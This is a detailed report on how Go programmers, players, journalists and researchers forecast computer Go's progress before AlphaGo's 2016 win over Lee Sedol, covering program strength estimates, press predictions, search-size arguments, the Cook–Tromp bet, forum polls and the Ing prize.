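# Expert forecasts of computer Go before AlphaGo

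## Go, its ranking system and the programs before AlphaGo

Go is a two-player board game that began in China more than 2,500 years ago. People have written programs to play it since the 1960s, but until well into the 2000s a decent club player could beat the best of them. Between the 1990s and 2015, Go programmers, professional players, computer scientists and journalists predicted that it would take anywhere from ten years to a century or more for a machine to beat the best humans. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol of South Korea, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one.

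Judging the forecasts requires knowing the scale Go players use to measure strength and roughly where the programs stood on it, which is harder to find out than the scale itself.

### The game

Black and White take turns placing a stone on one of the 361 intersections of a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Stones never move, but a player can capture an opposing stone or connected chain by occupying every empty point next to it. The aim is to surround more of the board than the opponent. A group of stones that encloses two separate empty spaces, which players call eyes, cannot be captured, because the opponent can never fill both at once. A group with no way to make two eyes is dead, even if it stays on the board until the end.

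The first player has 361 possible opening moves in Go and 20 in chess. After one move by each side, there are 129,960 possible sequences in Go and 400 in chess. Averaged over a whole game, a player has about 250 legal moves per turn in Go and about 35 in chess. Go has roughly 2 × 10^170 legal positions. In *AlphaGo*, DeepMind's announcement of its program, Silver and Hassabis (2016) put Go's search space at more than a googol (10^100) times that of chess.

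Go is difficult for computers because of its size and also because its positions are hard to evaluate. A chess program can count the pieces in any position and get a usable estimate of who is ahead. In Go all stones are alike, and a stone's value depends on whether its group will live, which may depend on a fight that will last another thirty moves. Programmers therefore had no quick and reliable evaluation function, which is a procedure that scores a position without playing the game out.

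### Kyu, dan and handicap stones

Beginners start at around 30 kyu and count down to 1 kyu as they improve. The next grade is 1 dan, or shodan, the mark of a strong club player, and amateur grades then count up to 6 or 7 dan. Professionals have a separate scale from 1 to 9 dan, with much smaller differences in strength between grades.

When two players of different strength meet, the weaker one usually takes Black and puts extra stones on the board before White's first move. Each of these handicap stones makes up for roughly one amateur grade, so a 3 dan who gives four stones to a 2 kyu should win about half the time. The handicap can therefore be used to measure a difference in strength. If a program wins half its games against players of a known grade when given nine handicap stones, it is about nine grades weaker than they are. A game without handicap stones is called an even game.

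computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* puts professionals and amateurs on a single scale, using the stated working assumptions that one professional grade is worth a third of a stone and that a 1-dan professional is equal to a 6⅓-dan amateur. A 9-dan professional then corresponds to a 9-dan amateur, and the whole range of professional grades spans less than three stones. National scales also differ by a grade or more. Liao Xingwen, a six-year-old Chinese boy who played in England in 2000, arrived as a 2 dan and proved to be a 4 dan by European standards.

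### How the programs worked

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that programming a computer to play a reasonable game of Go would require either formalising the principles of good strategy or designing a program that learns (quoted in the British Go Association's *History of Go-playing Programs*). For the next forty years, nearly everyone who wrote Go programs tried to formalise the principles.

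The result was the knowledge-based program, built mainly from hand-written rules and patterns. A typical one first joined stones into chains and chains into groups, then estimated how many eyes each group could make. An influence function, which Albert Zobrist introduced in a 1968 program, gave each stone an effect on the points around it that faded with distance, and the sum of these effects roughly mapped who was likely to own each region. The program then used a library of patterns and rules to generate candidate moves, including moves from standard corner sequences called joseki, moves to rescue a weak group, and invasions of the opponent's area. Small local searches checked whether particular captures worked. The program scored each candidate and played the highest-scoring one.

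By the end of the 1990s this produced sensible Go for long stretches. *Two Representative Computer Go Games* (Müller, 2001) reviewed the game between Go4++ and Goemate, two of the best programs of the day, that decided a 1999 tournament, and called the performance respectable. Both programs followed normal opening principles, built territory and avoided weak groups. At move 52 Go4++ lacked the detailed knowledge to find a stylish move but still played in the right area with the right idea. The game was very close until move 131, when Goemate retreated for no visible reason and lost more than ten points within a few moves. Müller, who wrote the Go program Explorer, attributed this to a bug.

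Chess programs relied on alpha-beta search instead. The program considers the legal moves and the replies to them down to a set depth, scores the final positions with an evaluation function, and works backwards, assuming that each side picks its best move. It skips lines that cannot change its choice. For example, if one move leaves a player a pawn ahead and the program finds a reply to a second move that costs the player a knight, it can ignore the other replies to the second move, which is already worse than the first. With the moves in the best possible order, a search of four single moves in chess examines about 2,450 final positions instead of 1.5 million. In Go, at 250 moves a turn, the figures are about 125,000 and 3.9 billion, and the program still has no good way to tell who is winning at the end of each line.

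According to the British Go Association, Jon Diamond's program of the early 1970s was probably the first to use alpha-beta search for Go, and it played at a strength of 20 to 25 kyu. Later programmers mostly kept the method for local questions, such as whether a chain could escape, and used their programs' rules to judge the whole board. As a result, Go programs gained little from faster computers. Computer-go.info describes this for the period from about 2000 to 2006, when chess programs used each new generation of processors to search deeper.

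Go programs began using Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) in 2006. MCTS builds a tree of possible moves and evaluates them with playouts, which are fast, partly random continuations of the game to its end. It runs more playouts for moves that have done well so far, and it can work without a hand-written evaluation function.

### How weak the programs of the 1990s were

Many of the best-known forecasts date from around 1997, when the strongest program was Chen Zhixing's Handtalk. On 12 November that year it played three Taiwanese trainee professionals for a prize from the Ing Foundation, and won two of the three games with an 11-stone handicap in each. Smart Games, the site of the American programmer David Fotland, describes the opponents in these contests as youth champions of around twelve years old and amateur 5 or 6 dan. An 11-stone handicap makes an even game between a 6 dan and a 6 kyu,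 so the result puts Handtalk at 6 kyu.

Nine months later, at the US Go Congress in Santa Fe, Martin Müller gave Fotland's program, The Many Faces of Go, a 29-stone handicap and won by six points. Müller gives his grade as amateur 6 dan, though the table of human–computer games at computer-go.info lists him as 5 dan. With 29 black stones on the board before his first move, Müller, playing White, had hardly any region where he could expect to live. By his account, he began by scattering stones to probe for weaknesses, and the program defended well. He then used a confused fight in the bottom left corner to secure one group and create further complications. By move 85 the program's group in that corner was down to one eye, and the program spent too many moves on a failed rescue and a counterattack in the centre. After move 207 he cut off a second black group in the lower right, which he could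 kill because its two eye spaces each looked safe but depended on each other. He wrote that most of the program's moves were quite reasonable.

If the game is taken as a measure of strength, The Many Faces of Go was weaker than 24 kyu, the level of someone who learned the rules a few weeks ago. A few months later, it won the Ing Foundation's tournament against the other leading programs.

Several more games from these years present the same problem. The table lists them with the program's grade, calculated by the simple rule of one grade per handicap stone. Where the human won every game, the figure is only an upper limit.

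| Date | Human side | Program | Handicap | Result | Grade implied for the program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 1997 | Janice Kim, 1-dan professional | Handtalk | 25 stones | Kim won | below about 20 kyu |
| November 1997 | three trainees, about 6 dan | Handtalk | 11 stones | program won 2 of 3 | about 6 kyu |
| July 1998 | Jean-loup Gailly, 5 kyu | Handtalk | 17 stones | Gailly won | below about 22 kyu |
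| August 1998 | Martin Müller, 6 dan | The Many Faces of Go | 29 stones | Müller won | below about 24 kyu |
| November 1998 | three trainees, about 6 dan | The Many Faces of Go | 9 stones | trainees won all 3 | below about 4 kyu |
| August 2000 | Liao Xingwen, 4 dan | Go4++ | 9 stones | Liao won | below about 6 kyu |

Handtalk appears here at 6 kyu and, four months earlier, at worse than 20 kyu. Kim won "by only a few points", according to Müller's *Computer Go Game Records*, so 25 stones was probably close to the largest handicap she could give and still win. The two figures still differ by about fourteen grades.

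People who discussed the programs at the time often rated them much more generously. On its page about a bet that began in 1997, computer-go.info gives the strength of that year's best programs as "around 1-kyu", one rank below shodan. The British Go Association's *Computer / Human Go Challenge*, from 2000, suggests 8 kyu for Go4++ but warns that any figure is doubtful. A 3-dan amateur named Matthews told the Taipei Times (2006) that the top programs had been about 8 kyu and might have risen to 7 kyu. If so, he should have found it hard to beat them with a nine-stone handicap in their favor, but he said he had not.

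Most of the disagreement comes from differences in how well the human knew the program. A single grade works for people because someone who loses to the same trick three times usually stops falling for it. A knowledge-based program did not change between games, so it would repeat a blunder whenever the same position arose, and an opponent who knew the position could steer towards it. By computer-go.info's estimate, someone who plays the same program persistently can improve his results against it by nine stones or more. Gailly, an ordinary club player at 5 kyu, had spent many games looking for such weaknesses. By contrast, two of the three young players who lost to Handtalk at 13 stones in 1995 had played it only once before. Liao adapted to Go4++ within an afternoon. Some of its moves surprised him, and he took them for trick plays. Once he realised that they were simply bad, he grew more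 confident and won the even game by 54½ points, then won again at nine stones.

Familiarity only partly explains the result of the 29-stone game. Müller thought the program's main fault was its style. It fought a stronger opponent on even terms when slow, very safe moves would have kept enough of its lead, and it had no special rules for playing that far ahead. Games between programs rarely exposed such weaknesses because both sides tended to surround territory quietly, and Müller remarked that this tournament style hid much of the complexity of Go. A grade based on such games, or on games against people who didn't know the program, would be too high. The conversion from handicap to grade is also doubtful for huge handicaps, and computer-go.info leaves games at 18 stones or more out of its graph.

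The 1 kyu figure still looks too generous. A 1 kyu should need about six stones against a 6 dan, but Handtalk needed eleven against teenagers and children who had not studied the program. A rating between 6 and 8 kyu best fits the games against unprepared opponents, though a prepared opponent could make the same programs look like beginners.

Estimates of the programs' strength affect the forecasts because they determine how much improvement was still needed. On computer-go.info's scale, a 9-dan professional is nine stones stronger than a 1-kyu player, fourteen stones stronger than a 6-kyu player, and more than thirty stones stronger than the level that Müller's game implies. Two people could therefore agree on how fast programs were improving and still differ by decades about when they would play at 9-dan professional level.

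### The matches that settled the question

AlphaGo combined MCTS with neural networks, which are systems that learn from examples. In a private match in London between 5 and 9 October 2015, it won 5–0 against Fan Hui, a 2-dan professional and three-time European champion. No program had previously beaten a professional in an even game on the full board. DeepMind announced the result on 27 January 2016. In Seoul that March, AlphaGo won 4–1 against Lee Sedol, a 9-dan professional whom Silver and Hassabis called the top player of the previous decade. Between 23 and 27 May 2017, in Wuzhen, China, it won all three of its games against Ke Jie, who had been world number one continuously for two years, according to Wikipedia's *Computer Go*.

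This report measures the forecasts below against March 2016. October 2015 is too early for predictions about the world's best players, because a 2-dan professional is more than two stones weaker than a 9-dan on computer-go.info's scale. A strict reader could instead use May 2017, when AlphaGo played Ke Jie. The extra fourteen months would make some difference to the few forecasts that came within a year or two, but none to those that missed by decades. Predictions about lesser goals, such as the first program to reach amateur 1 dan, need their own dates.

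## Predictions in newspapers and essays, 1990 to 2006

### The hundred years

The best-known forecast about computer Go appeared in The New York Times on 29 July 1997, less than three months after IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. In *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game*, George Johnson quoted Piet Hut as saying that "it may be a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go" and "maybe even longer". The article also explained why the methods that had worked for chess did not work for Go.

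Hut was an astrophysicist at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and a fan of Go, but not a Go programmer. He based his forecast on how weak the programs were, saying that a reasonably intelligent person who took up Go could beat all of them within a few months. That was roughly true if the person also learned the program's habits, and it fits Martin Müller's 29-stone win a year later, which Müller analysed in *Two Representative Computer Go Games*. But it only describes how strong the programs were in 1997. A forecast also needs some idea of how fast they were improving, and Hut's quoted remarks don't include one.

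David Fotland, who wrote the program The Many Faces of Go, told Johnson that brute-force searching, Deep Blue's method of examining enormous numbers of move sequences, was "completely and utterly worthless for Go", and that a program had to "play smart like a person". His program recognised about 1,100 patterns, each of which prompted a sequence of suggested moves, and used about 200 broader ideas, such as attacking a weak group. It considered only five or ten of the roughly 200 moves available in a typical turn. Fotland did not predict in print when a program would beat the champions.

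The other four people in the article gave no date either. Chen Zhixing, the author of Handtalk, called Go "the highest intellectual game". Hans Berliner, an expert on computer chess, pointed out that losing a pawn usually decides a chess game at world championship level, while a Go player can lose a whole fight and move on to others. David Mechner and Tim Klinger, graduate students at New York University, were working on an algorithm to recognise living and dead groups, and Mechner described the difficulty of programming a fuzzy idea such as stones that might end up connected. The closest thing to a forecast from the programmers was a joke Johnson made at the end of the article. He wrote that they hoped the Ing Foundation's $1.4 million prize for beating a human champion, due to expire in 2000, would be extended for another century or two.

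The hundred-year prediction came from one enthusiast outside the field, but later articles presented it as a widely held view. Johnson repeated the quotation after the Lee Sedol match, in *To Beat Go Champion, Google's Program Needed a Human Army* (*The New York Times*, 2016), and called it "the prevailing wisdom". Later headlines credited it to "AI experts". Other coverage from the same week in 1997 does not support the claim that the view was widely held. Peterson's *Silicon Champions of the Game* (1997) described an exhibition of game programs at an artificial intelligence conference and judged Handtalk the farthest from championship level, behind the programs for backgammon, bridge, checkers, chess, Othello and Scrabble, but gave no date for when a Go program might reach that level. A survey from 1997 is a better source for the range of opinion than either article.

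When Johnson wrote to him in 2016, Hut replied, "I was way off, clearly, with my prediction." He had been thinking of a century, but the event took less than nineteen years. In 2000 Donald Wunsch, a neural network researcher, reported that leading players were also talking of a hundred years, but said he was more optimistic.

Quotations like these show what someone believed on a particular date, and often why, but they are poor evidence of how many others agreed. A reporter explaining why computers cannot play Go is unlikely to quote someone who expects them to manage it in fifteen years, and Johnson chose his six speakers with that story in mind. None of them was a professional Go player. The quotations also omit probabilities. Someone who saw a one-in-four chance of a computer champion by 2020 and someone who thought the idea absurd could both have said "it may be a hundred years". Hut's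 remark was badly wrong as a central estimate, but nobody can tell how confident he was.

### Levy's 2035

David Levy, who named a specific year in his forecast, was a former Scottish chess champion who had spent most of his adult life working on game-playing programs. He had a good record of predicting computer chess. In 1968 he bet the artificial intelligence researchers John McCarthy and Donald Michie £500 that he would not lose a chess match to a computer within ten years, and he won. He later correctly predicted that a program would first beat a reigning world champion in a match in 1997.

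Levy described his Go forecasts in HuffPost UK's *The Games Computers Play*, which he wrote after AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui and a month before the match with Lee Sedol. He first predicted that no program would win a match against a professional by 1994, which was correct by more than twenty years. He then told "anyone who would listen" that programs would reach world-champion level in about 2035, which was nineteen years too late. Both forecasts come from his own later account, so it is unclear when he first settled on 2035 or whether he ever changed it. He was still expecting a long wait in 2002, when, according to the Taipei Times, he suggested that Go might be the "final bastion" against the machines.

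Levy had two reasons: the number of possible moves, and the fact that strong players could not explain what they knew to programmers. An expert would say that one side had "better shape", and other experts would agree, but none of them could define shape or put a number on it. Levy asked how programmers could make rapid progress without getting this knowledge from the experts.

He said he was wrong because he had not allowed for Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, deciding to work on Go, and had not foreseen that a program could learn to judge positions from a large collection of master games. The first reason is a weak excuse, since a forecast that runs to 2035 should allow for somebody very able taking up the problem. The second concerns how programs judge positions, which was central to his argument and to nearly everyone else's.

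### Two tables of expected strength

Researchers in computer games published shorter-term forecasts. *Which games will survive?* (Allis, van den Herik and Herschberg, 1991) predicted how well programs would play various games in 2000. It was written for a conference at the second Computer Olympiad, a tournament for game programs held in London in August 1990. In 2000, Jaap van den Herik and two other colleagues drew up a similar table for 2010. Tsan-sheng Hsu's lecture slides, *Games solved* (2013), reproduce both tables. In them, "world champion" means equal to the best human player, "over champion" means definitely better, and "grand master" means able to beat most people.

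| Game | Forecast made in 1990 for 2000 | Forecast made in 2000 for 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Checkers | over champion | solved |
| Chess | world champion | over champion |
| Go on a 9 × 9 board | grand master | world champion |
| Go on the full 19 × 19 board | amateur | amateur |

The chess forecast for 2000 came true in 1997, and it was bolder than it looks now. Allis's 1994 thesis, *Searching for Solutions in Games and Artificial Intelligence*, recorded that some people still expected the chess champion to hold out for decades, while others thought he would lose before 2000.

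The forecasts for full-board Go were right both times, but they were easy to meet because "amateur" covers everyone from a beginner to a 7 dan. The best programs were around 6 to 8 kyu in the late 1990s, and Tsan-sheng Hsu lists them at amateur 1 dan in 2010, so they gained six to eight grades without leaving the category. The tables give no year for beating the best players, but they imply that it would not happen by 2010. This was correct, as was Levy's forecast for 1994. Informed people were good at judging that programs would not beat the best players in the next few years, but they had much less evidence for predicting when programs would.

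### The articles of 2002 and 2006

Five years after Johnson's article, The New York Times published another on computer Go, *In an Ancient Game, Computing's Future* (Hafner 2002). Hafner interviewed several programmers, including Fotland and Michael Reiss, the London computer scientist who wrote Go4++. Fotland said that the previous five years had brought small improvements and no breakthroughs. Reiss thought it unlikely that a program would thrash a strong player "any time soon", and imagined that Go would remain "a juicy problem that people talk about for many decades to come". In the second remark, Reiss was predicting how long the problem would stay interesting, so it should not be read as a forecast that computers would need many decades to win. His only definite claim about playing strength is the first remark, which gives no date.

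Two days later the chess software company ChessBase published the article with its own objections in *Forget chess* (2002). Its editors thought a number-crunching solution to Go far more likely than a breakthrough in simulating intuition, because developers of chess programs had explored human-style pattern recognition and ended up with fast search. In the discussion of mykej's post *NYT Story On Go Programs And AI* on the technology site Slashdot, one reader remembered people saying the same things about chess 25 years earlier: it had too many combinations, it took too much intuition, and players could not describe what they did. He added that Go had received only a fraction of the work that chess had, so nobody could yet know which game was harder.

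The comparison with chess was a good reason to distrust the word "never", but a weaker reason to expect success soon. *The Way to Go*, an editorial from about the same time in the ICGA Journal, a periodical on computer games, counts more than a dozen doctoral theses and more than 50 tournament programs over three decades of work on Go, yet still puts the best programs at an intermediate amateur level. Unlike chess programs, Go programs had not improved steadily as computers got faster. ChessBase's guess about the method turned out half right, since AlphaGo did search heavily but relied on learned pattern recognition to decide what to search. Feng-hsiung Hsu, one of Deep Blue's designers, later backed brute force outright. Shriver (2007), in *Former Deep Blue Research working on Go*, quotes his hope of a project to "dethrone the best human players".

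The longest forecast of the period with a calculation behind it appeared in August 2006. The Taipei Times article from that month is a reprint of a piece by Charles Arthur, which computer-go.info's *Articles about Computer Go in the Press* lists under the Guardian for 3 August. Arthur asked Bob Myers, who ran a website called Intelligent Go, whether brute force would eventually work. Myers estimated that judging a Go position took at least 100 times as long as judging a chess position, and that Go offered four times as many choices at each move. Together, he said, these made the task 10^27 times harder than computer chess. Computing power was doubling every 18 months, so a computer might play Go by these methods "sometime in the 22nd century". (The reprint lost a superscript and gives the ratio as "1,027 times", which would have put the date at about 2021.)

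Myers's forecast was conditional. He was answering a question about chess-style search, and his estimate says nothing about when some other method might succeed.

### How much bigger was the search?

Almost every argument for a long wait began with the size of the game. Johnson gave the clearest figures. If a program looks fourteen single moves ahead, chess, with 35 choices at each turn, has 35^14 continuations, or about 4 × 10^21. Go, with 200 choices, has 200^14, or about 1.6 × 10^32. Alpha-beta search reduces these at best to about their square roots, which Johnson gave as 50 or 60 billion for chess and ten thousand trillion (10^16) for Go. At Deep Blue's speed of 200 million positions a second, a computer would take a year and a half to choose one move in Go.

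Reiss made the same comparison for Hafner and got a much larger gap, saying that a Go computer would take about 30,000 years to look as far ahead as Deep Blue could in three seconds of chess. Only Myers converted his own estimate into a date. The table converts all three, counting from the year of each article and using Myers's assumption that computing power doubles every 18 months.

| Estimate | How much more computing Go needs than chess | Doublings | Year reached |
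|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson, 1997 | about 170,000 times | 17 | about 2023 |
| Reiss, 2002 | about 3 × 10^11 times | 38 | about 2059 |
| Myers, 2006 | 10^27 times | 90 | about 2140 |

The three estimates span more than a century, mostly because small differences in the assumptions multiply at every move. Myers's ratio implies a search about forty moves deep, since 100 × 4^41 is close to 10^27. At Johnson's depth of fourteen moves, the same assumptions give a ratio of about 3 × 10^10 and a date around 2058. Johnson's figures imply that a Go program could search as deeply as Deep Blue within 26 years. They appeared in the same article as Hut's estimate of a hundred years.

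The number of possible positions is also a poor guide to difficulty. Go-moku, in which players try to get five stones in a row, has about 10^105 possible positions on a 15 × 15 board. Chess has about 10^46, according to Tsan-sheng Hsu. Yet Allis's thesis describes how go-moku was solved in August 1992, with a proof that the first player can always force a win. The solution worked because a player who threatens to complete a row leaves the opponent very few sensible replies, so a program can follow chains of threats and ignore almost all other moves.

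### Evaluation and the knowledge players could not state

Experts saw the game's size as an obstacle, but they considered the lack of an evaluation function more fundamental. Hafner wrote that if processing power were the only obstacle, faster computers would eventually overcome it.

The piece values that Johnson listed for chess, from 1 for a pawn to 9 for a queen, give only a crude score. A deep search makes up for much of this, because many mistakes lead to lost pieces a few moves later. In Go, a single move can kill a large group and reverse the apparent score, so counting territory in the middle of a game is a poor guide to who is winning. A deeper search that scores positions this way is still unreliable.

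Anders Kierulf, who wrote the program SmartGo, told Hafner that by the middle of a game most Go programs could evaluate only a couple of dozen positions a second. A typical chess program evaluated about 300,000.

If search was not enough, a program would need judgement, and strong players were the obvious source. Programmers who tried to learn from them ran into Levy's problem. McCarthy told Hafner that good players can recognise a good move but "can't explain to you why it's a good move", or even how they know. Daniel Bump, a Stanford mathematician who worked on the program GNU Go, said that players subconsciously prune the variations they consider. He said that where he would look at ten variations, a computer might have to look at thousands or even a million positions, and could still reach the wrong conclusion. Programmers therefore had to guess at the rules behind this skill, and their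 guesses depended on how well they played. Fotland said that much of what he had programmed as a beginner was "just plain wrong".

Together, these points made a serious case for expecting decades of further work. The argument was that Go was too large to search without good judgement, and that only strong players had this judgement but could not put it into words. Programmers would therefore have to reconstruct it rule by rule, as they had been doing for thirty years with modest results.

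### Learning without an explanation

The argument also assumes that a program can acquire a strong player's judgement only if somebody first expresses it as rules. Supporters rarely stated this assumption, and it was wrong. Strong players could not explain good shape, but they had been playing it for centuries and had left records of their games. A learning program can take a position from such a game, predict the next move, compare its prediction with the expert's move, and adjust itself to predict better. After enough examples it tends to choose moves with good shape, although neither the player nor the programmer has defined the term. Johnson explained in The New York Times in 2016 that AlphaGo's networks learned from millions of moves by human players and then improved by playing against themselves. He compared this with machine translation, which had advanced when researchers stopped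 trying to specify what it means to understand a language and gave computers many texts that people had already translated.

Forecasters in 1997 already had examples of programs that learned to evaluate positions without anyone writing down human judgements for them. Peterson's article, published four days after Johnson's, describes TD-Gammon, a backgammon program by Gerald Tesauro of IBM. It used a neural network that learned by playing huge numbers of games against itself, and several programs built on the same idea ranked among the world's top twenty players. But there was a good reason to think Go was different, because the method had generally worked less well in games without an element of chance, including chess, checkers, Othello and Go. In backgammon, the dice seemed to lead the program into a wide variety of positions during training, so it learned to handle situations it might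 otherwise never have met.

Go programmers in Hafner's article had also thought of both parts of AlphaGo's training, but could not yet do them. Fotland said that in the long run the only way to write a strong program was "to have it learn from its own mistakes", and that nobody knew how. Reiss had an idea for a program that would learn by analysing professional games, but had not pursued it because it would take too much time away from updating Go4++. Fotland's comment is more useful than Hut's, even though it contains no number, because he identified learning as what Go programs lacked and admitted that he could not say when anyone would work out how to do it.

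At Microsoft's laboratory in Cambridge, Thore Graepel and David Stern, a doctoral student, pursued the idea of learning from experts. Ross, writing for Microsoft Research around 2004, reported that Graepel had spent many years thinking about how to make a program that could beat even an average player. By August 2006 the team had fed about 180,000 professional games into their system. Graepel, an amateur 1 dan, argued that the losers' moves were worth learning too, because even a losing professional played much better than any program.

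The resulting program chose a move in about ten milliseconds and played at around 10 kyu, when the best conventional program was at about 9 kyu. Graepel said it needed to get better at noticing when groups were in danger of capture. Its play was evidence that a program could learn some of what experts knew without having it explained, and it nearly matched programs built on decades of hand-written rules. But it was still some eighteen grades below a 9-dan professional on computer-go.info's scale, and few people would have predicted from it that a program would be world champion within ten years.

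## Surveys, bets, a prize and a prediction market

A reporter chooses whom to quote, and the people quoted lose nothing if they are wrong. A survey puts the same question to many people, and a bet gives forecasters something to lose. Computer Go had both in 1997, the year of Piet Hut's hundred-year estimate, and more polls and markets followed. The forecasts were mostly much shorter than his.

### Cook's survey and Tromp's bet

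In 1997 Darren Cook, a British programmer living in Japan, asked Go programmers and others when a program would first reach 1 dan. According to *Computers are very good at the game of Go* (2012), a programmer's blog post, he also asked when a program would beat the world champion. computer-go.info mentions only the first question. Neither account gives the answers or the number of respondents, so there is no typical date to compare with Hut's.

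In response to the answers, John Tromp, a Dutch researcher who gave his own grade as 1 kyu, wondered whether people would still make "such optimistic estimates" with $1,000 at stake. He offered to bet that nobody would produce a program able to beat him over ten games before 2011, and Cook took the bet. Many of the answers probably put a 1-dan program well before 2011, since Tromp's offer would have made little sense otherwise.

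The respondents may have misjudged how strong the programs were. If the best programs of 1997 were around 1 kyu, as computer-go.info reports, they were only one grade below 1 dan, and even a forecast of five years was cautious. But they were more likely 6 to 8 kyu, which is six to eight grades below 1 dan.

Cook also had a personal interest in the question. In a 1997 description of his program, he wrote that he had been working on it for four years, full-time since May, and that he wanted it to play at shodan level or above. The program searched little and relied on accurate evaluation, and it could classify many groups as alive or dead without search. Go programmers knew the obstacles best, but people who spend years on a problem have usually convinced themselves that they can solve it.

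Tromp was betting that he could hold off the machines himself, as David Levy had done in chess in 1968. Levy risked more relative to his income. He told HuffPost UK readers that his £500 stake was more than half a year's salary, and that he later won a second bet, with the computer expert Dan McCracken, covering another five years. A thousand dollars payable after thirteen years is a mild penalty for being wrong, although Cook joked in the comments on a Polldaddy poll that Japan's lack of inflation had preserved its value for him. An even-money bet is also weak evidence of how confident each side was. It shows that Tromp thought he would probably hold out until 2011 and suggests that Cook thought he probably wouldn't, but either man could have been nearly certain or almost undecided.

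### How the terms decided the result

Cook and Tromp agreed to settle the bet at the London Open Go Tournament on 28 to 31 December 2010, the last four days on which Cook could still win it. Their 1997 terms had left much open, allowing any hardware that Cook could bring to the playing site, which he took to mean equipment a serious enthusiast might have at home. The two men first capped its value at $5,000. They later agreed that a computer in the room had to play the first two games, while Cook could use a remote machine for the others. They also scheduled seven games instead of the original ten.

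They also had to agree on the speed of play. The first plan gave each side 40 minutes plus 20 seconds a move, but Tromp wanted longer games, and they settled on 90 minutes each followed by 20 moves every five minutes. Several people who discussed the match thought slow games favoured the human. One Polldaddy commenter demanded that the organisers shorten the time.

Two other changes mattered more. Tromp had improved by about two grades since 1997 and was now a European 2 dan, so a program could reach 1 dan on schedule and still lose to him. The strongest program, Zen, also did not play, as its author, the Japanese programmer Yoji Ojima, had said it would not. Zen already held a rating well above 1 dan on KGS, an internet Go server, and computer-go.info pointed out before the match that on paper it should beat Tromp. Cook used David Fotland's The Many Faces of Go instead, and Tromp won 4–0.

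The optimists therefore lost the bet, but they were not clearly wrong about the survey question. Someone who told Cook in 1997 that a 1-dan program would appear by 2010 could cite Zen's KGS rating, although KGS grades were slightly easier to earn than European ones. *John Tromp Faces a New Challenger in Shodan Go Bet Rerun*, published in the American Go E-Journal in January 2012, still described the date when computers would reach an "international shodan" as formally unresolved.

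### The rematch, and two polls of Go players

Tromp played Zen over KGS that same month, with no money at stake, and lost 3–1. Zen ran on one twelve-core computer, and its author apparently thought this version was half a stone to a stone weaker than the one that usually played on the server.

Members of the Go forum Life in 19x19 voted on both matches beforehand. The 2010 poll is in *The Shodan Go Bet* (2010), and the second is in *Rerun of the Tromp-Taylor bet* (2012), a thread that hyperpape opened two days before the first game.

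| | December 2010 | January 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Program | The Many Faces of Go | Zen |
| Place | London, in person | online, from New York and Japan |
| Games planned | up to seven | up to five |
| Stake | $1,000 | none |
| Votes for Tromp | 22 of 36 | 15 of 39 |
| Votes for the program | 7 of 36 | 24 of 39 |
| Result | Tromp 4–0 | Zen 3–1 |

(In 2010 two more voters thought the match too close to call, and five chose a joke answer in which Kasparov switched games to defend humanity.)

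The majority was right both times, and in 2012 the most popular answer, with 13 votes, was the exact score. Each match was only a few days away, between a known player and a program that many of the voters had watched. Their success therefore shows that they understood how strong the programs already were, but it is much weaker evidence that they could predict progress five or ten years ahead.

Some members gave longer forecasts in the discussion around the first poll. A strong amateur who posted as Magicwand wrote that he could not lose to a computer in his lifetime, because a single bad move can lose a game of Go and programs would not read complicated positions well. Another member, Mike Novack, thought it "close to certain" that programs would not match a high-ranking professional any time soon, even after another breakthrough as large as the last one. AlphaGo matched one a little over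 five years later. A third member expected computers to beat humans much sooner than in fifty years, unless an unforeseen obstacle stopped progress.

John Fairbairn, who was rooting for Tromp, gave the most detailed reasons for doubting the programs' grades. He thought that people did not take games against programs seriously and had not yet studied their weaknesses, and that professionals went easy on them out of politeness. He gave an example from shogi, or Japanese chess. When he went to Japan to help market a British shogi program, a senior professional gave it a four-piece handicap and, Fairbairn believed, let it win. A major newspaper interviewed the visitors about the win soon afterwards. He also suspected that a program would not notice its own mistakes but a professional would, and would adapt.

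His doubts were reasonable in 2010, and one forum member, a European 1 dan, tested them by playing a program rated 1 dan on KGS. He won the first game by more than 160 points, then gave the program three stones and won by more than 50. He narrowly lost the next two games, at two and three stones, and won another even game by 70 or 80 points. He concluded that the program was overrated. But such doubts concern programs' current strength, and if programs are gaining about a grade a year, an error of two or three grades moves a forecast by only a few years.

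One commenter on the Polldaddy page, evidently a developer of The Many Faces of Go, wrote that no existing program could play at European 1 dan on any amount of hardware because the algorithms still had problems, but that a program should reach that level "within a few years". Another, Terry McIntyre, expected somebody to have a machine with 32 to 128 processors playing at European 2 dan by the end of 2011. Zen finished beating a European 2 dan on 18 January 2012, using fewer processors than McIntyre had expected, so his forecast was off by less than three weeks, if at all.

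During the discussion of the rematch, Magicwand still denied that computers could beat him on the full board. hyperpape replied that programs had been gaining more than one stone a year for four years, and that he had "almost zero doubt" that one would beat Magicwand within ten years. Magicwand was a strong amateur, and so easier to beat than a top professional, but hyperpape based his prediction on a measured rate of improvement.

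*Computers are very good at the game of Go* was written after the match by a player of about 1 dan, who admitted that he hadn't expected a computer to beat someone of his strength any time soon. He had hoped that brute-force methods would fail at Go and that programmers would have to learn how human thinking works. He now wrote that, for all anyone knew, the same version of Zen might become world champion with a few orders of magnitude more computing time. Readers objected that Zen contained more hand-written Go knowledge than he had acknowledged, and that it was probably only about European 3 dan in slow tournament games.

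### The Ing prize

The Ing Foundation of Taiwan, which began an annual tournament for Go programs in 1987, offered the largest sum ever attached to the question. Each year's winner then played trainee professionals of about amateur 6 dan for more money. The prizes rose as the handicap fell, up to 40 million Taiwanese dollars (more than US$1 million) for beating the trainees without handicap stones. By the time the contest ended, programs had won only the prizes for handicaps of 11 stones or more.

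Press reports often made the top prize sound harder to win than it was. Johnson's 1997 article called it a prize for beating a human champion, and the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Chips Stacked to Master Japanese Chess* described it as a reward for the first computer to beat a professional. A program that could beat the trainees in even games would still have been about three stones weaker than a 9-dan professional on computer-go.info's scale.

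A sponsor who promises a million dollars for something with a 1% chance of happening would pay $10,000 on average and get a lot of publicity, so the offer shouldn't be read as a forecast. The prize going unclaimed also doesn't show that programmers thought the goal was a century away, because the money was too remote to live on. Michael Reiss, whose Go4++ had sold more than 250,000 copies, told the Los Angeles Times that good secretaries earned more than he did, and that he kept going because he wanted to be world champion.

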